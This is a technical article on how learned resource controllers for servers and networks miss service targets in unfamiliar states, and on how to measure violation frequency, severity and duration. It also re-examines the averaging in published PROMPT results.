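# Constraint violations by reinforcement-learning resource controllers in unseen states: how to measure and contain them

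## Learned resource controllers and the conditions they are trained on

A resource controller is a program that repeatedly decides how much of a shared resource each workload gets. The resource may be processor time, memory bandwidth, copies of a server program or radio spectrum. The controller has to allocate it sparingly while keeping some measure of service quality, such as response time or packet loss, within a target. Operators have traditionally written fixed rules for this. For well over a decade, researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. Such a controller can learn relations that nobody would think to write as rules. But it learns them under its training conditions, and load, software and hardware change afterwards. When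 conditions differ from those in training, the controller can choose badly and cause the service to miss its target.

### One server, two kinds of work

Suppose a server runs Redis, a program that keeps data in memory and answers requests from websites. People are waiting for the answers, so response time (latency) matters. Redis rarely needs the whole machine, so the operator uses the spare capacity for background jobs that have no deadline, such as a fluid-dynamics simulation. Operators have a strong incentive to share machines this way. *RAPID* (Penney, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts average processor use at no more than 50–60% in data centres that assign jobs to machines but do not manage the sharing inside each machine. However, the simulation competes with Redis for access to memory and for the processor's power budget. Penney and colleagues' controller, also called RAPID, divides memory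 bandwidth and clock frequency between the two.

At each step the controller receives a state, a list of numbers describing the present situation, and responds with an action. RAPID's state holds nine readings from the processor's event counters for Redis (instructions completed, cycles spent waiting for memory and so on), one figure for how much load the background jobs could put on shared memory, and the current latency, measured or predicted. Its action combines one of six bandwidth settings with one of six frequency settings, which gives 36 possible actions. The frequency settings range from 2,400 MHz for Redis and 3,300 MHz for the background jobs to 3,300 MHz for Redis and 800 MHz for the background jobs.

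The policy is the learned rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is a small neural network that estimates the future reward of each setting, and the controller picks the setting with the highest estimate for each resource. The control interval, the time between two decisions, is 0.2 seconds. A more conventional learned controller in the same experiments decided every 5 seconds, because latency measured over a single second was a poor signal to learn from and could differ from its long-run average by more than 100%.

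The reward is the score that follows each action, and in RAPID the latency target enters the policy only through it. Write $\rho$ for latency divided by its target. Then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\min(\rho,\ 2.5) & \text{if } \rho > 1 \\ 0.33\,F + 0.67\,M - \max(\rho - 0.5,\ 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ and $M$ stand for the frequency and the bandwidth left to the background jobs. With a target of 10 milliseconds, a latency of 8 ms takes 0.3 off whatever the controller earned for the background jobs, 12 ms gives −1.2, and 25 ms and 200 ms both give −2.5. Penney and colleagues cap the penalty on the reasoning that every severe miss calls for the same response, which is to throttle the background jobs as hard as possible.

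Other controllers penalize missed targets differently. In *PROMPT* (Penney, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier controller from much the same group, a bad allocation can make dropped network packets overshoot their target a thousandfold, so the penalty grows with the logarithm of the overshoot. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty of 0.01 per step for each running copy of a server program and a flat penalty of 1 for any step that misses the target, however narrowly.

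All of these designs penalize missing the target, but a policy can still come out ahead if it gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. Suppose the background term in RAPID's formula runs from 0 to 1. An aggressive policy with a background term of 0.9 at $\rho = 0.9$ receives a reward of 0.5 per step. If it overshoots to $\rho = 1.2$ on every tenth step, its total over ten steps is 9 × 0.5 − 1.2 = 3.3. A cautious policy with a background term of 0.5 at $\rho = 0.7$ never misses the target and totals 3.0, so the aggressive policy is better by the plain sum of rewards.

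### Targets, and what it means to keep them

A QoS target is a limit on some measure of quality of service. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, gives the usual definitions of three related terms. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as latency. A service-level objective (SLO) is the operator's target for it. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences, often a rebate or a penalty, to missing the objective. As Google points out, most people who speak of an "SLA violation" mean a missed SLO, whereas violating an actual SLA could lead to a lawsuit.

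How the operator aggregates latency measurements matters as much as the target number. RAPID's target applies to 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, so up to 1% of requests can exceed the target even in an interval that meets it. An average would hide more slow requests. Google gives the example of a service whose typical request takes about 50 ms while 5% of requests take 20 times as long. An alarm on average latency would not have gone off all day, even though the latency of those slow requests changed considerably.

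Then there is the run as a whole: may the controller miss the target now and then, or never? Let $c_t$ equal 1 if interval $t$ misses the target and 0 otherwise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing such a constraint. The most common is cumulative. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, it limits the expected total,

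$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le \xi .$$

An instantaneous constraint is much harsher. In its strictest form it requires $c_t = 0$ with probability 1 in every interval.

A day has 17,280 five-second intervals. A 1% limit on the average violation rate permits violations in 172 of them, which may be scattered through the day or may form 14 minutes of continuous failure at the evening peak. Good service at other hours does not help users caught in that failure. For some quantities, though, limiting the total is appropriate. In an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car has to reach a charging station on the energy in its battery, and it hardly matters when during the trip it uses that energy. Results reported as averages can hide brief increases in violations. *OnSlicing* (2021), a learned controller for dividing up a mobile network, kept violations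 at zero on average while it learned, with spikes of up to 1%.

Keeping the average number of misses low enough does limit the chance of any miss, because the probability of at least one miss can never exceed the expected number of misses. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on robots, turns this into a cost function. Over a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$. A run with $N$ unsafe steps therefore costs $N - \delta$ (again without discounting), and keeping the expected cost at or below zero keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below $\delta$. For a day on the server and $\delta = 0.01$, this allows an average of one missed interval in a hundred days, which is far stricter than allowing misses in 1% of intervals. A low chance of any miss does not guarantee a low average, however. A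 controller that is perfect on 199 days out of 200 and misses 1,000 intervals on the remaining day has only a 0.5% chance of a bad day, yet it averages five misses a day.

Penney and colleagues state RAPID's problem in the strict form, in which the target must be met at every timestep. But they train on a discounted sum of rewards, which penalizes misses without enforcing the target. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a given allocation will never cause a miss, because the operator of a public cloud doesn't know in advance what the workloads will do.

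### What the training covered

The training distribution is the range of situations a controller encountered during training and how often it encountered each. On the Redis server, it depends on the request rates, the background jobs and the machine. It also depends on the controller's own choices, since a controller that rarely starves Redis gets little experience of recovering when it does. An unseen, or out-of-distribution, state is one that training left out or covered too thinly for the controller to learn from. The boundary is fuzzy. Eleven continuous readings almost never repeat exactly, so a state counts as seen if training included enough similar states in which the same action was right.

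Operating conditions can differ from training conditions in four ways, and a controller that handles one may fail under another.

The load can change in level or in pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on a request rate that wandered at random between 30 and 250 per minute, then ran them without retraining on five other patterns. One has bursts of up to 300 requests per minute, which is outside the training range. Another jumps from 80 to 240 and back. Both levels are within the training range and only the suddenness of the jumps is new, so a check on load level alone would not flag this pattern.

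A service may run alongside background jobs that the controller did not see in training. Penney and colleagues trained PROMPT's policy with only two background programs and evaluated it with 22 others. To help it handle unfamiliar programs, they discarded processor counters whose readings varied by orders of magnitude between programs. They also had the controller set allocations for the high-priority service and derived the background jobs' share from those, so that the policy would not depend on which jobs were running or how many.

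The system's response to an action can change even when the state looks familiar, because the operator has moved the service to a different processor or installed a new release. *FIRM* (Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) planned for this by starting each new round of training from previously trained controllers. A controller trained in a simulator faces a similar change on the day it is deployed, because the real system responds differently from the simulated one. Meta AI (2019) tried to narrow this gap in mvfst-rl, a platform for training network traffic controllers, by running the controller asynchronously, so that data can keep flowing while it computes its next decision. An imperfect model can increase both resource use and violations. In the *OnSlicing* experiments, a method that relied on a mathematical model of the network had more of both than the rule-based baseline.

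The fourth change is in the latency target, which can change even when traffic and hardware stay the same. RAPID's state includes the latency but not the target, so if the target drops from 10 ms to 8 ms, the policy keeps taking actions suited to 10 ms until it has learned from the changed rewards.

RAPID can do that because it keeps learning while it runs. For such a controller, an unseen state is one it has not encountered yet, and there are more of these at the start than at any later time. RAPID begins with no experience of a new service and tries about 20 allocations for 5 seconds each before it switches to its short interval. Earlier learned controllers could need several hours to settle, but the average workload in public clouds runs for less than one or two hours.

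In the same experiments, the conventional controller's latency overshot the target by an average of 0.03% when demand on the main service was steady and 0.74% when demand varied, counting intervals that met the target as zero. The increase differed widely between services. Average overshoot rose from zero to 1.39% for the web server Nginx but did not change for an image-classification service. Penney and colleagues attribute the rise to inappropriate decisions in previously unseen states. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate this cause, because the controller also acted only every 5 seconds, and reacting late to a familiar surge would also increase the overshoot.

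### The same problem in other systems

The resource and the limit vary from field to field.

- In server autoscaling, the controller allocates replicas (running copies of a program), and the limit is on latency or errors. Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, try to hold average latency within 50 ms. Because queue lengths are hidden from their controller, they give it the last eight observations instead of one.
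- In mobile network slicing, which splits one physical network into several virtual ones, the controller allocates bandwidth to each slice and has to limit the loss of service quality. *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an example with tests beyond the training traffic.
- For video streaming over wireless links, *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Media Streaming at the Wireless Edge* (2024) considers the allocation of radio resource blocks or of places in priority queues. The constraint is the limited priority capacity, and the aim is a better experience for viewers.
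- In congestion control, the controller sets the rate at which a sender puts data on the network, and has to keep delay and packet loss down.

### A rule that needs no training

A learned controller has to justify itself against simple rules, and the best known of these is the autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Every 15 seconds by default, it applies the formula in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*:

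$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 replicas run at an average of 90% processor use against a target of 75%. Since 50 × 90/75 = 60, the autoscaler adds ten. The formula assumes that work spreads evenly, so that 60 replicas at 75% carry the same load as 50 at 90%. Two rules keep the count from fluctuating. The autoscaler does nothing while the ratio of actual to target use is within 10% of 1, so 80% against a target of 75% changes nothing. Before removing replicas, it also uses the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes, so a short lull does not reduce capacity. A recent addition lets the count fall to zero, provided that the autoscaler uses a metric that exists without any running replicas, such as the length of a queue (Kubernetes,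 2026).

This rule has no training distribution. It does the same division at any load, and if an operator changes the target, its output changes at the next step. Its weakness is that it relies on processor use, which is a proxy for latency only where the processor is the bottleneck. Qiu and colleagues recorded latency spikes caused by competition for memory bandwidth, the same resource that Redis and the simulation compete for. During those spikes, processor use hardly moved and the autoscaler could not help.

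The rule is hard to outperform where processor use is a fair signal. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rule, with a target of 70%, cost less on all six traffic patterns than any learned controller with a tolerable number of violations. It had no violations on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic. On bursty traffic, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more.

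## How an unfamiliar state leads to a missed target

When a policy chooses badly in an unfamiliar state, the service misses its target only if it has too little slack to absorb the bad choice. How long it keeps missing the target depends on what the controller measures afterwards and on the state its action has left the system in. Engineers can use logs to find which of these steps went wrong if the logs record the controller's inputs and actions as well as the latency or packet loss.

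### The network answers even where it has no data

Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the training data. Nothing constrains the network's outputs far from those data, but the controller still acts on those outputs. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure called model exploitation, in which a learned model's mispredictions lead the controller to take poor or even catastrophic actions.

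Suppose a controller, like RAPID, estimates the future reward of each setting and picks the one with the highest estimate. In a new state, setting A has a true value of 0.4, while setting B will cause a miss and has a true value of −1.2. The controller's network has no experience of B under such a load and estimates 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the controller picks B. With dozens of settings to choose from, a single large overestimate is enough to cause a bad choice. During training, the controller would correct its estimate after the bad result, but a policy that has stopped learning will pick B again whenever the state recurs.

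A combination of settings can also be new when every setting in it is familiar. PROMPT controls five quantities, with 8, 11, 5, 5 and 7 options, for a total of 15,400 possible allocations. Its network chooses each quantity through a separate set of outputs, so it needs only 36 outputs but can produce combinations it never tried. Penney and colleagues compared it with Twig+, a controller that uses the same kind of network but learns from measured packet loss. Most of Twig+'s violations followed moves that changed every resource at once. PROMPT's worst violations came from single outliers, in which it briefly cut the main service's memory bandwidth or clock frequency during heavy demand, although nearly all the surrounding decisions were appropriate.

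In the logs, this error appears as an action that jumps for an interval or two while the readings hardly change. If the log stores the network's reward estimates, the estimate for the chosen action will be far above the reward that followed. Readings outside the range recorded in training are further evidence of this error, but the error is possible without them, since a learned model may be inaccurate even in familiar states, as Kang and colleagues point out.

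### Small errors near a cliff

Penney and colleagues measured how much packet loss a slightly wrong allocation can cause. They ran a broadband gateway, the software through which an internet provider's customers reach its network, under high demand on the same processor as a job training a neural network. They varied the training job's share of the cache (fast memory on the processor, divided into units called ways) and the restriction on its memory bandwidth. The table shows the highest loss recorded in some of these tests, in packets per second.

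| Cache ways for the background job | 90% restriction | 80% | 70% | 60% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 291 | 393 | 25,779 | 56,529 | 63,926 |
| 7 | 236 | 443 | 2,937 | 18,387 | 24,490 |
| 5 | 118 | 228 | 923 | 21,523 | 17,758 |
| 2 | 230 | 162 | 474 | 10,021 | 12,982 |

With nine cache ways, easing the bandwidth restriction from 90% to 80% raises the loss by about a third, and the next step multiplies it by 66. Penney and colleagues report a 10- to 100-fold increase for this step, which holds for the largest cache shares. With two ways, the same step only triples the loss, and the sharp increase comes one step later. A policy therefore cannot learn a bandwidth setting that is safe in general. The point where the loss rises sharply also changes with demand on the main service.

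Queueing theory gives a simple picture of why. In the standard textbook queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average response time is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. Suppose that $\mu$ is 100 and the policy wrongly takes away 15. At 50 arrivals per second, the average response time rises from 20 to 29 ms. At 80 arrivals it rises from 50 to 200 ms. At 90 the server can no longer keep up, and the queue grows for as long as the setting lasts. A policy with experience mostly of light load would have good evidence that taking away 15 is harmless.

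A cliff is easy to recognize in the log afterwards, because loss or latency rises tenfold in the interval after one setting changes by one notch under steady load. It is harder to predict. The rise in loss from 291 to 393 packets per second gives little warning of the jump to 25,779, so an alarm on the trend in packet loss would probably come too late. A plot of loss against each setting, drawn separately for each level of load, shows where the cliff is.

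### Feedback that misleads

A controller can learn about a cliff only from its measurements, which can mislead it even when load and allocation stay constant. Penney and colleagues held both constant for the gateway and measured packet loss every second for about 1,000 seconds. Some readings were more than ten times the average. The causes include chance events in the processor, such as cache misses and system interrupts. Penney and colleagues estimate that judging the worst case of a single allocation may take around 100 seconds of observation, but PROMPT makes a decision every three seconds.

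Suppose a risky allocation produces a spike in 1% of seconds, with each second independent of the others. A three-second trial will have no spike 97% of the time. Ten such trials will all be free of spikes 74% of the time, and the controller will then have received ten good rewards for a risky allocation. The controller can also misjudge a safe allocation, because a spike during a trial counts against the allocation being tried.

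To avoid this, PROMPT calculates its reward from a prediction of the worst packet loss in the next 100 seconds. RAPID also bases its decisions on predictions. But a predictor is a learned model too, so it can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. When PROMPT's predictor encountered background programs that were absent from its training data, its average error was 17 packets per second in the range up to the target and 161 over the full range, so the reward is least accurate for severe violations.

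Chance spikes appear in logs as short violations with no preceding change in load or allocation. An operator can learn almost nothing about the allocation in force from one spike, but can identify risky allocations by comparing how often spikes occur under each one at similar load over weeks.

Readings can also arrive late. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports simulations in which a simple threshold rule, with no learning, acted on readings that were ten seconds old. The rule kept adding replicas after it had added enough, then kept removing them after it had removed enough, so the number of replicas swung between its minimum and maximum. At the low points, demand reached about three times capacity. Under the same delay, a controller built to the Kubernetes autoscaler's specification, including its two rules against fluctuation,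 stayed within a narrow band.

An operator can see such swings in a log that records both when each reading was taken and when it arrived, because the actions fit the load of ten seconds earlier better than the current load. The operator needs to know a controller's normal rate of changes before treating a high rate as a symptom. Khilji and colleagues also ran a learned autoscaler, published by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini in 2019, that made roughly 1,500 changes per test window under undisturbed conditions, compared with 56 for the threshold rule.

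Finally, the controller may not be the only program changing the allocation. For example, an operator may leave the Kubernetes autoscaler switched on beside a learned one. The learned controller requests eight replicas, but the Kubernetes autoscaler resets the number to six at its next check. Latency rises, and the learned controller records a poor reward for eight replicas even though eight hardly ran. The survey *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) warns that poor coordination among programs managing a Kubernetes system can lead to conflicting scaling operations and unstable control. A sign of this conflict is a gap between the number of replicas requested and the number running that lasts longer than a replica takes to start.

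### What the controller cannot observe

At the Technical University of Munich, Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*, brought several of these problems together. They ran two autoscalers based on PPO, the algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' tests, on real-world and synthetic workloads, and found unstable policies and degraded performance. They name three causes:

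- drift in the workload or the system, to which the policy fails to generalize;
- interference from the orchestration layer (the software, such as Kubernetes, that starts, places and stops programs), which obscures what caused what;
- metrics that are unreliable or arrive late.

They argue that all three violate an assumption of reinforcement learning. The standard theory assumes that the controller observes the full state $s_t$, and that the probabilities of the next state, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, depend only on that state and the action $a_t$ and stay the same over time. An autoscaler receives only an observation $o_t$, which omits part of the state. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat autoscaling as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the true state is hidden.

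An autoscaler may read four replicas, 70% processor use and a latency of 40 ms both when two more replicas are about to finish starting and when the orchestration layer is about to shut one down. The right actions differ, but a policy that uses only the current readings must treat both cases alike. A state can therefore be new in a way that matters while every reading looks ordinary, and comparing the readings with the training data will not detect it. A history of readings, such as the eight observations in *Learning to Remember*, helps when the past reveals the hidden part of the state, as it often does with queues, but it cannot reveal a pending shutdown that has not yet affected the metrics.

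The Munich work is a six-page paper from the 2025 workshop *Practical Adoption Challenges of ML for Systems* (PACMI), which invited position papers and short papers. Two autoscalers are enough to show that these failures happen, but not to show how common they are or whether a rule would do better under the same conditions.

Khilji and colleagues tested that comparison on three well-known learned controllers, Rossi's autoscaler and two that schedule computing jobs. They registered nine predictions beforehand that the learned controller would lose more than its comparator under delayed readings, heavier-tailed workloads or small hostile changes to its inputs, and seven of the predictions failed. They do not conclude that the learned controllers are robust, because some comparators were so weak. With delayed readings, Rossi's autoscaler was 965 cost units better than the threshold rule but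 only 23 better than the Kubernetes equivalent, which had the lower cost when readings were not delayed. The measures were job slowdown, completion time and a combined cost in which missed targets are one term, so the results provide little evidence about violations themselves.

### Leaving the training data one ordinary step at a time

A controller can also put the system in an unfamiliar state through its own actions, even ordinary ones such as removing replicas during a lull. Suppose most lulls in training lasted, but this one ends early. The service then faces heavy load with few replicas, a combination that was rare in training. The policy's next action is therefore less reliable, and a poor one moves the system further from the training data.

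Forbidding unlikely actions at each step is not enough to keep a controller in familiar states. This precaution uses a density model, which estimates how common each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ was in the training data, and requires $P(s_t, a_t) \ge c$ at every step. Kang and colleagues show that an action can meet this limit and still lead to a state from which every possible action falls below it. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone that flies straight on because there is no obstacle immediately ahead, and then can't turn in time to avoid a tree.

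A Lyapunov density model scores an action by the least familiar moment that lies ahead. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system will stay near a resting point. In its least restrictive form the score is

$$G(s_0, a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \dots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \bigl[-\log P(s_t, a_t)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is large where there is little data. The maximum is its value at the point along a path with the least data, and the minimum corresponds to taking the best possible later actions.

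Suppose action 1 has a density of 0.4 now but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.02. Action 2 has a density of 0.2, and so does the best action at every later step. With a limit of 0.1, the one-step check allows both actions, and action 1 counts as the more familiar. In natural logarithms, $G$ is at least 3.9 for action 1 and 1.6 for action 2. The limit becomes $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$, which excludes only action 1.

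To compute $G$, one starts from the density model and repeatedly replaces each value by

$$\max\Bigl\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Each round looks one step further ahead. In the example, the first round raises the score of action 1 from 0.9 to 3.9.

Planning several steps ahead with an ordinary density model does not reliably keep a controller in states the data covers. For any planning horizon of $H$ steps, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which a planner obeys the density limit throughout, then reaches a state where every action has almost no support in the data. The planner fails even though it knows the system and the data distribution exactly. In the same case, a Lyapunov density model keeps the density at $1/(2(H+1))$ or more.

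How the training data was collected also matters. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outward if left alone. If the data comes from random actions, the controller can keep the system in well-covered states only within a small region near the centre. If it comes from a noisy controller that kept steering the system back, the controller can do so within most of the well-covered region. By analogy, logs of a service that recovered from many near misses should be more useful to a resource controller than logs of random allocations.

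The guarantee assumes that the state and action fully determine the next state. On a server, the next state also depends on how many requests users send, and no allocation can keep an unprecedented surge within the training data. The model is also learned, so it can err in unfamiliar states, which weakens the guarantee. Kang and colleagues tested the model on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood-glucose control. The hopper fell over when the limit was too loose and stood still when it was too strict. A controller can also stay close to the data and still miss its target, because the data may contain many violations.

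When the controller causes the drift, the log shows the state's distance from the training data growing over several intervals before the target is missed, with an unremarkable action in each. A surge from outside makes the distance jump at the same moment as the load. For drift, the decision to examine is the one at which the distance began to grow, which may be well before the first violation.

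### Bad decisions and unavoidable overloads

Some violations are not the policy's fault. Write $y(s,a)$ for the latency or loss that allocation $a$ produces in state $s$, and $\tau$ for the target. If the service misses the target although another available allocation would have met it, the controller made a bad decision. If

$$\min_a y(s,a) > \tau,$$

no allocation in that interval could have met it. Penney and colleagues note that some packet loss was inevitable at the gateway's high demand. Across all 40 combinations of cache share and bandwidth restriction that they measured, the lowest figure was 118 packets per second. If the target had been 100, no combination of these two settings would have met it, though changes to clock frequency might have helped.

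To find out which case applies, an operator can replay the recorded load on a test machine. Trying all of PROMPT's 15,400 allocations for 100 seconds each would take almost 18 days, so it makes sense to start with the one that gives the main service everything. If the service still misses its target, the machine was too small for the load. The replay has to begin well before the miss, because the controller may have caused it by giving the service too little earlier and letting a backlog build up, even if it was giving the service everything by the time of the miss.

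An unfamiliar state need not cause a violation. The policy may generalize correctly, or the service may have enough slack that a wrong action does no damage, as with the queue above at 50 arrivals per second. PROMPT had no violations with 8 of the 22 background programs that were new to its policy. When Zhang and colleagues moved trained autoscalers to five new traffic patterns, some algorithms adapted and others collapsed, so the new traffic alone did not determine the result.

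A large change in a policy's decisions can leave the overall result almost unchanged. In one test, Khilji and colleagues misled DeepRM, a learned job scheduler, by making small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Its preferred action changed in about 70% of states, but its lead over a conventional scheduler in average job slowdown fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. The reason is unknown. Many of the available actions may have been about equally good, but the interference did no detectable extra harm when Khilji and colleagues cut the choice from ten actions to three. A short run of severe delays could also be hidden by the average.

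## Measuring violations by frequency, size and duration

A controller can miss its target often, by a wide margin, or for a long time without a break. A change that makes violations rarer can make the remaining ones worse, so the ranking of two controllers may depend on the measure. Evaluations of resource controllers usually report one number for how often the controller missed its target and another for how badly.

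### The basic measures

Let $y_t$ be the latency or loss measured in interval $t$, $\tau$ the target, and $\rho_t = y_t/\tau$ their ratio, so that $\rho_t = 1.2$ means 20% over the target. If a run has $T$ intervals and $N$ of them miss the target, then

$$f = \frac{N}{T}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1} \rho_t .$$

Here $f$ is the violation frequency. Many papers report $1-f$ instead and call it the QoS guarantee, which is misleading because it is a share measured after the fact. $S$ is QoS tardiness, the usual measure of violation severity. It is the ratio of the measured value to the target, averaged over only the intervals that missed it.

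In their work on RAPID, Penney and colleagues argue that neither number alone gives the effect on users. Even the pair is hard to interpret when one controller has frequent minor violations and another has rare severe ones. They therefore introduced a single score, the weighted QoS violation percent:

$$W = 100 \times \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(\rho_t,\,1) \;-\; 1\right].$$

An interval that meets the target by any margin counts as zero, so fast responses at night cannot offset slow ones at the evening peak. The score, $W = 100\,f\,(S-1)$, combines the other two measures.

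Suppose latency is measured over ten five-second intervals against a target of 10 ms, and it is 9 ms in eight of them, 12 ms in one and 18 ms in one. The violation frequency is 20%, the tardiness averaged over the two violations is (1.2 + 1.8)/2 = 1.5, and the weighted score is 100 × 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 10%.

The score is a percentage of the target, but it is easy to misread as a percentage of the time. The conventional learned controller in the RAPID experiments scored 0.74% when demand varied, which means its average overshoot was 0.74% of the target, or 0.074 ms on a target of 10 ms. You can't tell from the score alone how often the controller missed the target, because missing by 1% in 74% of intervals and missing by 1,000% in 0.074% of intervals both give 0.74%.

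A related measure is the time integral of overshoot, the area between the latency curve and the target wherever the curve is above it:

$$V = \int \max\bigl(y(t) - \tau,\ 0\bigr)\,dt \;\approx\; \Delta \sum_{t} \max(y_t - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of an interval. In the example it is (2 + 8) × 5 = 50 millisecond-seconds. Dividing $V$ by the target and by the length of the run gives $W/100$, so the two measures differ only in scale. The difference matters for single incidents. Half a minute at 25 ms against a target of 10 ms has an integral of 450 millisecond-seconds whenever it happens. Its weighted score is 1.25% if the test lasts an hour and 0.05% if the test lasts a day. An evaluator can therefore improve a controller's score simply by adding quiet hours to the test.

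All four measures give the same result for scattered misses as for one continuous failure. To record duration, one can treat each unbroken run of missed intervals as an incident and report the number of incidents, their average length and the length of the longest. The frequency is then the number of incidents times their average length, divided by $T$. A service hovering around its target will produce many one-interval incidents that users experience as a single incident, so it helps to require several good intervals in a row before counting an incident as over.

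### Two controllers with the same score

Suppose controller A is 5% over the target in 10% of intervals, and controller B is 1,000% over in 0.05% of them. Both have a weighted score of 0.5%. If the target is 10 ms, A's latency is 10.5 ms for a total of two hours and 24 minutes a day, and users will not notice the extra 0.5 ms. B's latency is 110 ms for about 43 seconds a day, and any program that times out after 100 ms will fail.

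| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation frequency | 10% | 0.05% |
| Tardiness | 1.05 | 11 |
| Weighted QoS violation percent | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 99.9th percentile of measured/target | 1.05 | 1 or less |
| Average overshoot in the worst 0.1% of intervals | 5% | 500% |
| Mean squared overshoot | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| Weighted score with overshoot capped at 150% | 0.5% | 0.075% |

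The simplest remedy is to publish the frequency and the tardiness beside the score. Any two of the three determine the third, so only one extra number is needed.

Percentiles of $\rho_t$ can help, but they can miss rare violations. For B, the 99.9th percentile is within the target because B's violations take up only half of the worst 0.1% of intervals. Averaging $\rho_t$ over that worst 0.1% includes these violations. A day has 17,280 intervals, so the worst 0.1% is only 17 intervals, and a test of an hour or two is too short to estimate the average.

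Another way to show severity is to give the frequency at several thresholds. *DYVERSE* (2018), a system that adjusts the resources of services running near the edge of a network, reports violation rates with tolerances of 0%, 5% and 10% above the latency target. With a 10% tolerance, A's violations would disappear and B's would all remain. If $F(x)$ is the share of intervals whose overshoot is greater than $x$, then

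$$\frac{W}{100} = \int_0^\infty F(x)\,dx ,$$

so the weighted score is the area under the curve of which *DYVERSE* gives three points. Plotting the whole curve takes little space and hides much less than the area does.

If a single number is unavoidable, averaging $\max(\rho_t - 1, 0)^p$ makes the weight on large overshoots explicit. This average is the weighted score when $p = 1$ and approaches the frequency as $p$ approaches 0. With $p = 2$ the weight is convex, and B scores 200 times worse than A. Choosing $p$ means deciding how many intervals at 5% over are as bad as one at 1,000% over, which is 200 with $p = 1$ and 40,000 with $p = 2$. Few operators could defend either figure, which is a reason to report the components separately.

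A cap has the opposite effect to a convex weight. Limiting each overshoot to 150% of the target makes B look almost seven times better than A. A cap makes sense if users have already given up by the time the delay reaches it, so that further delay does no more damage. It also keeps one faulty reading from dominating the result. Otherwise, a cap hides the size of the violations an operator most needs to know about, so a capped score should come with the number of intervals that reached the cap.

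### How the averaging changed PROMPT's result

Penney and colleagues published results for PROMPT and Twig+, a measurement-based alternative, in enough detail to show the effects of these choices. Both controllers ran the broadband gateway alongside 22 background programs that were new to their policies.

In the 2022 version of the paper, 0.7% of PROMPT's actions led to violations, compared with 2.97% of Twig+'s. Average tardiness was 3.34 for PROMPT and 9.64 for Twig+. Subtracting 1 gives overshoots of 234% and 864%, so Penney and colleagues call Twig+'s violations 3.7 times as severe.

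The appendix lists the tardiness for each program, and 3.34 and 9.64 match these values only as geometric means (the 22nd root of the product of 22 values). A geometric mean reduces the influence of large values, which a severity measure should capture. The arithmetic means are 12.8 and 24.7, which reduces the severity advantage to a factor of about 2.

Both averages also give every program the same weight, however many violations it had, and count a program with no violations as 1.00. A controller can therefore lower its "severity" by missing the target in fewer programs, even if its remaining violations are just as bad. The published violation rates are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 decisions per program. If so, PROMPT missed the target in 46 of 6,600 intervals and Twig+ in 196. If each program's tardiness is a plain average over its missed intervals, the average over all missed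 intervals can also be calculated.

| How tardiness is averaged | PROMPT | Twig+ | Ratio of overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over programs | 3.34 | 9.64 | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic mean over programs | 12.8 | 24.7 | 2.0 |
| Mean over all missed intervals | 30 | 31 | 1.1 |

By the last measure, PROMPT's violations were about as severe as Twig+'s, and PROMPT had a quarter as many. But the similarity in severity depends heavily on one program, an electromagnetics simulation called GemsFDTD. Without it, the averages over missed intervals are 12 and 21.

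With GemsFDTD, PROMPT missed the target less often than Twig+ (1.7% of intervals against 8.7%), but its typical violation was larger (a tardiness of 174.3 against 100.2). Which controller looks better therefore depends on whether violations are measured by frequency or by size. The weighted score, which reflects total overshoot, is about 290% for PROMPT and 860% for Twig+, so PROMPT did better overall on that measure.

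These ratios look alarming partly because the target is very small. Penney and colleagues say that operators of such gateways commonly aim to lose at most 0.0001% of packets, so a tardiness of 174 would mean losing 0.017%. A latency 174 times its target, however, would make almost any service unusable. Because tardiness figures for packet loss and latency are not comparable, a paper that reports a ratio should also give the absolute value.

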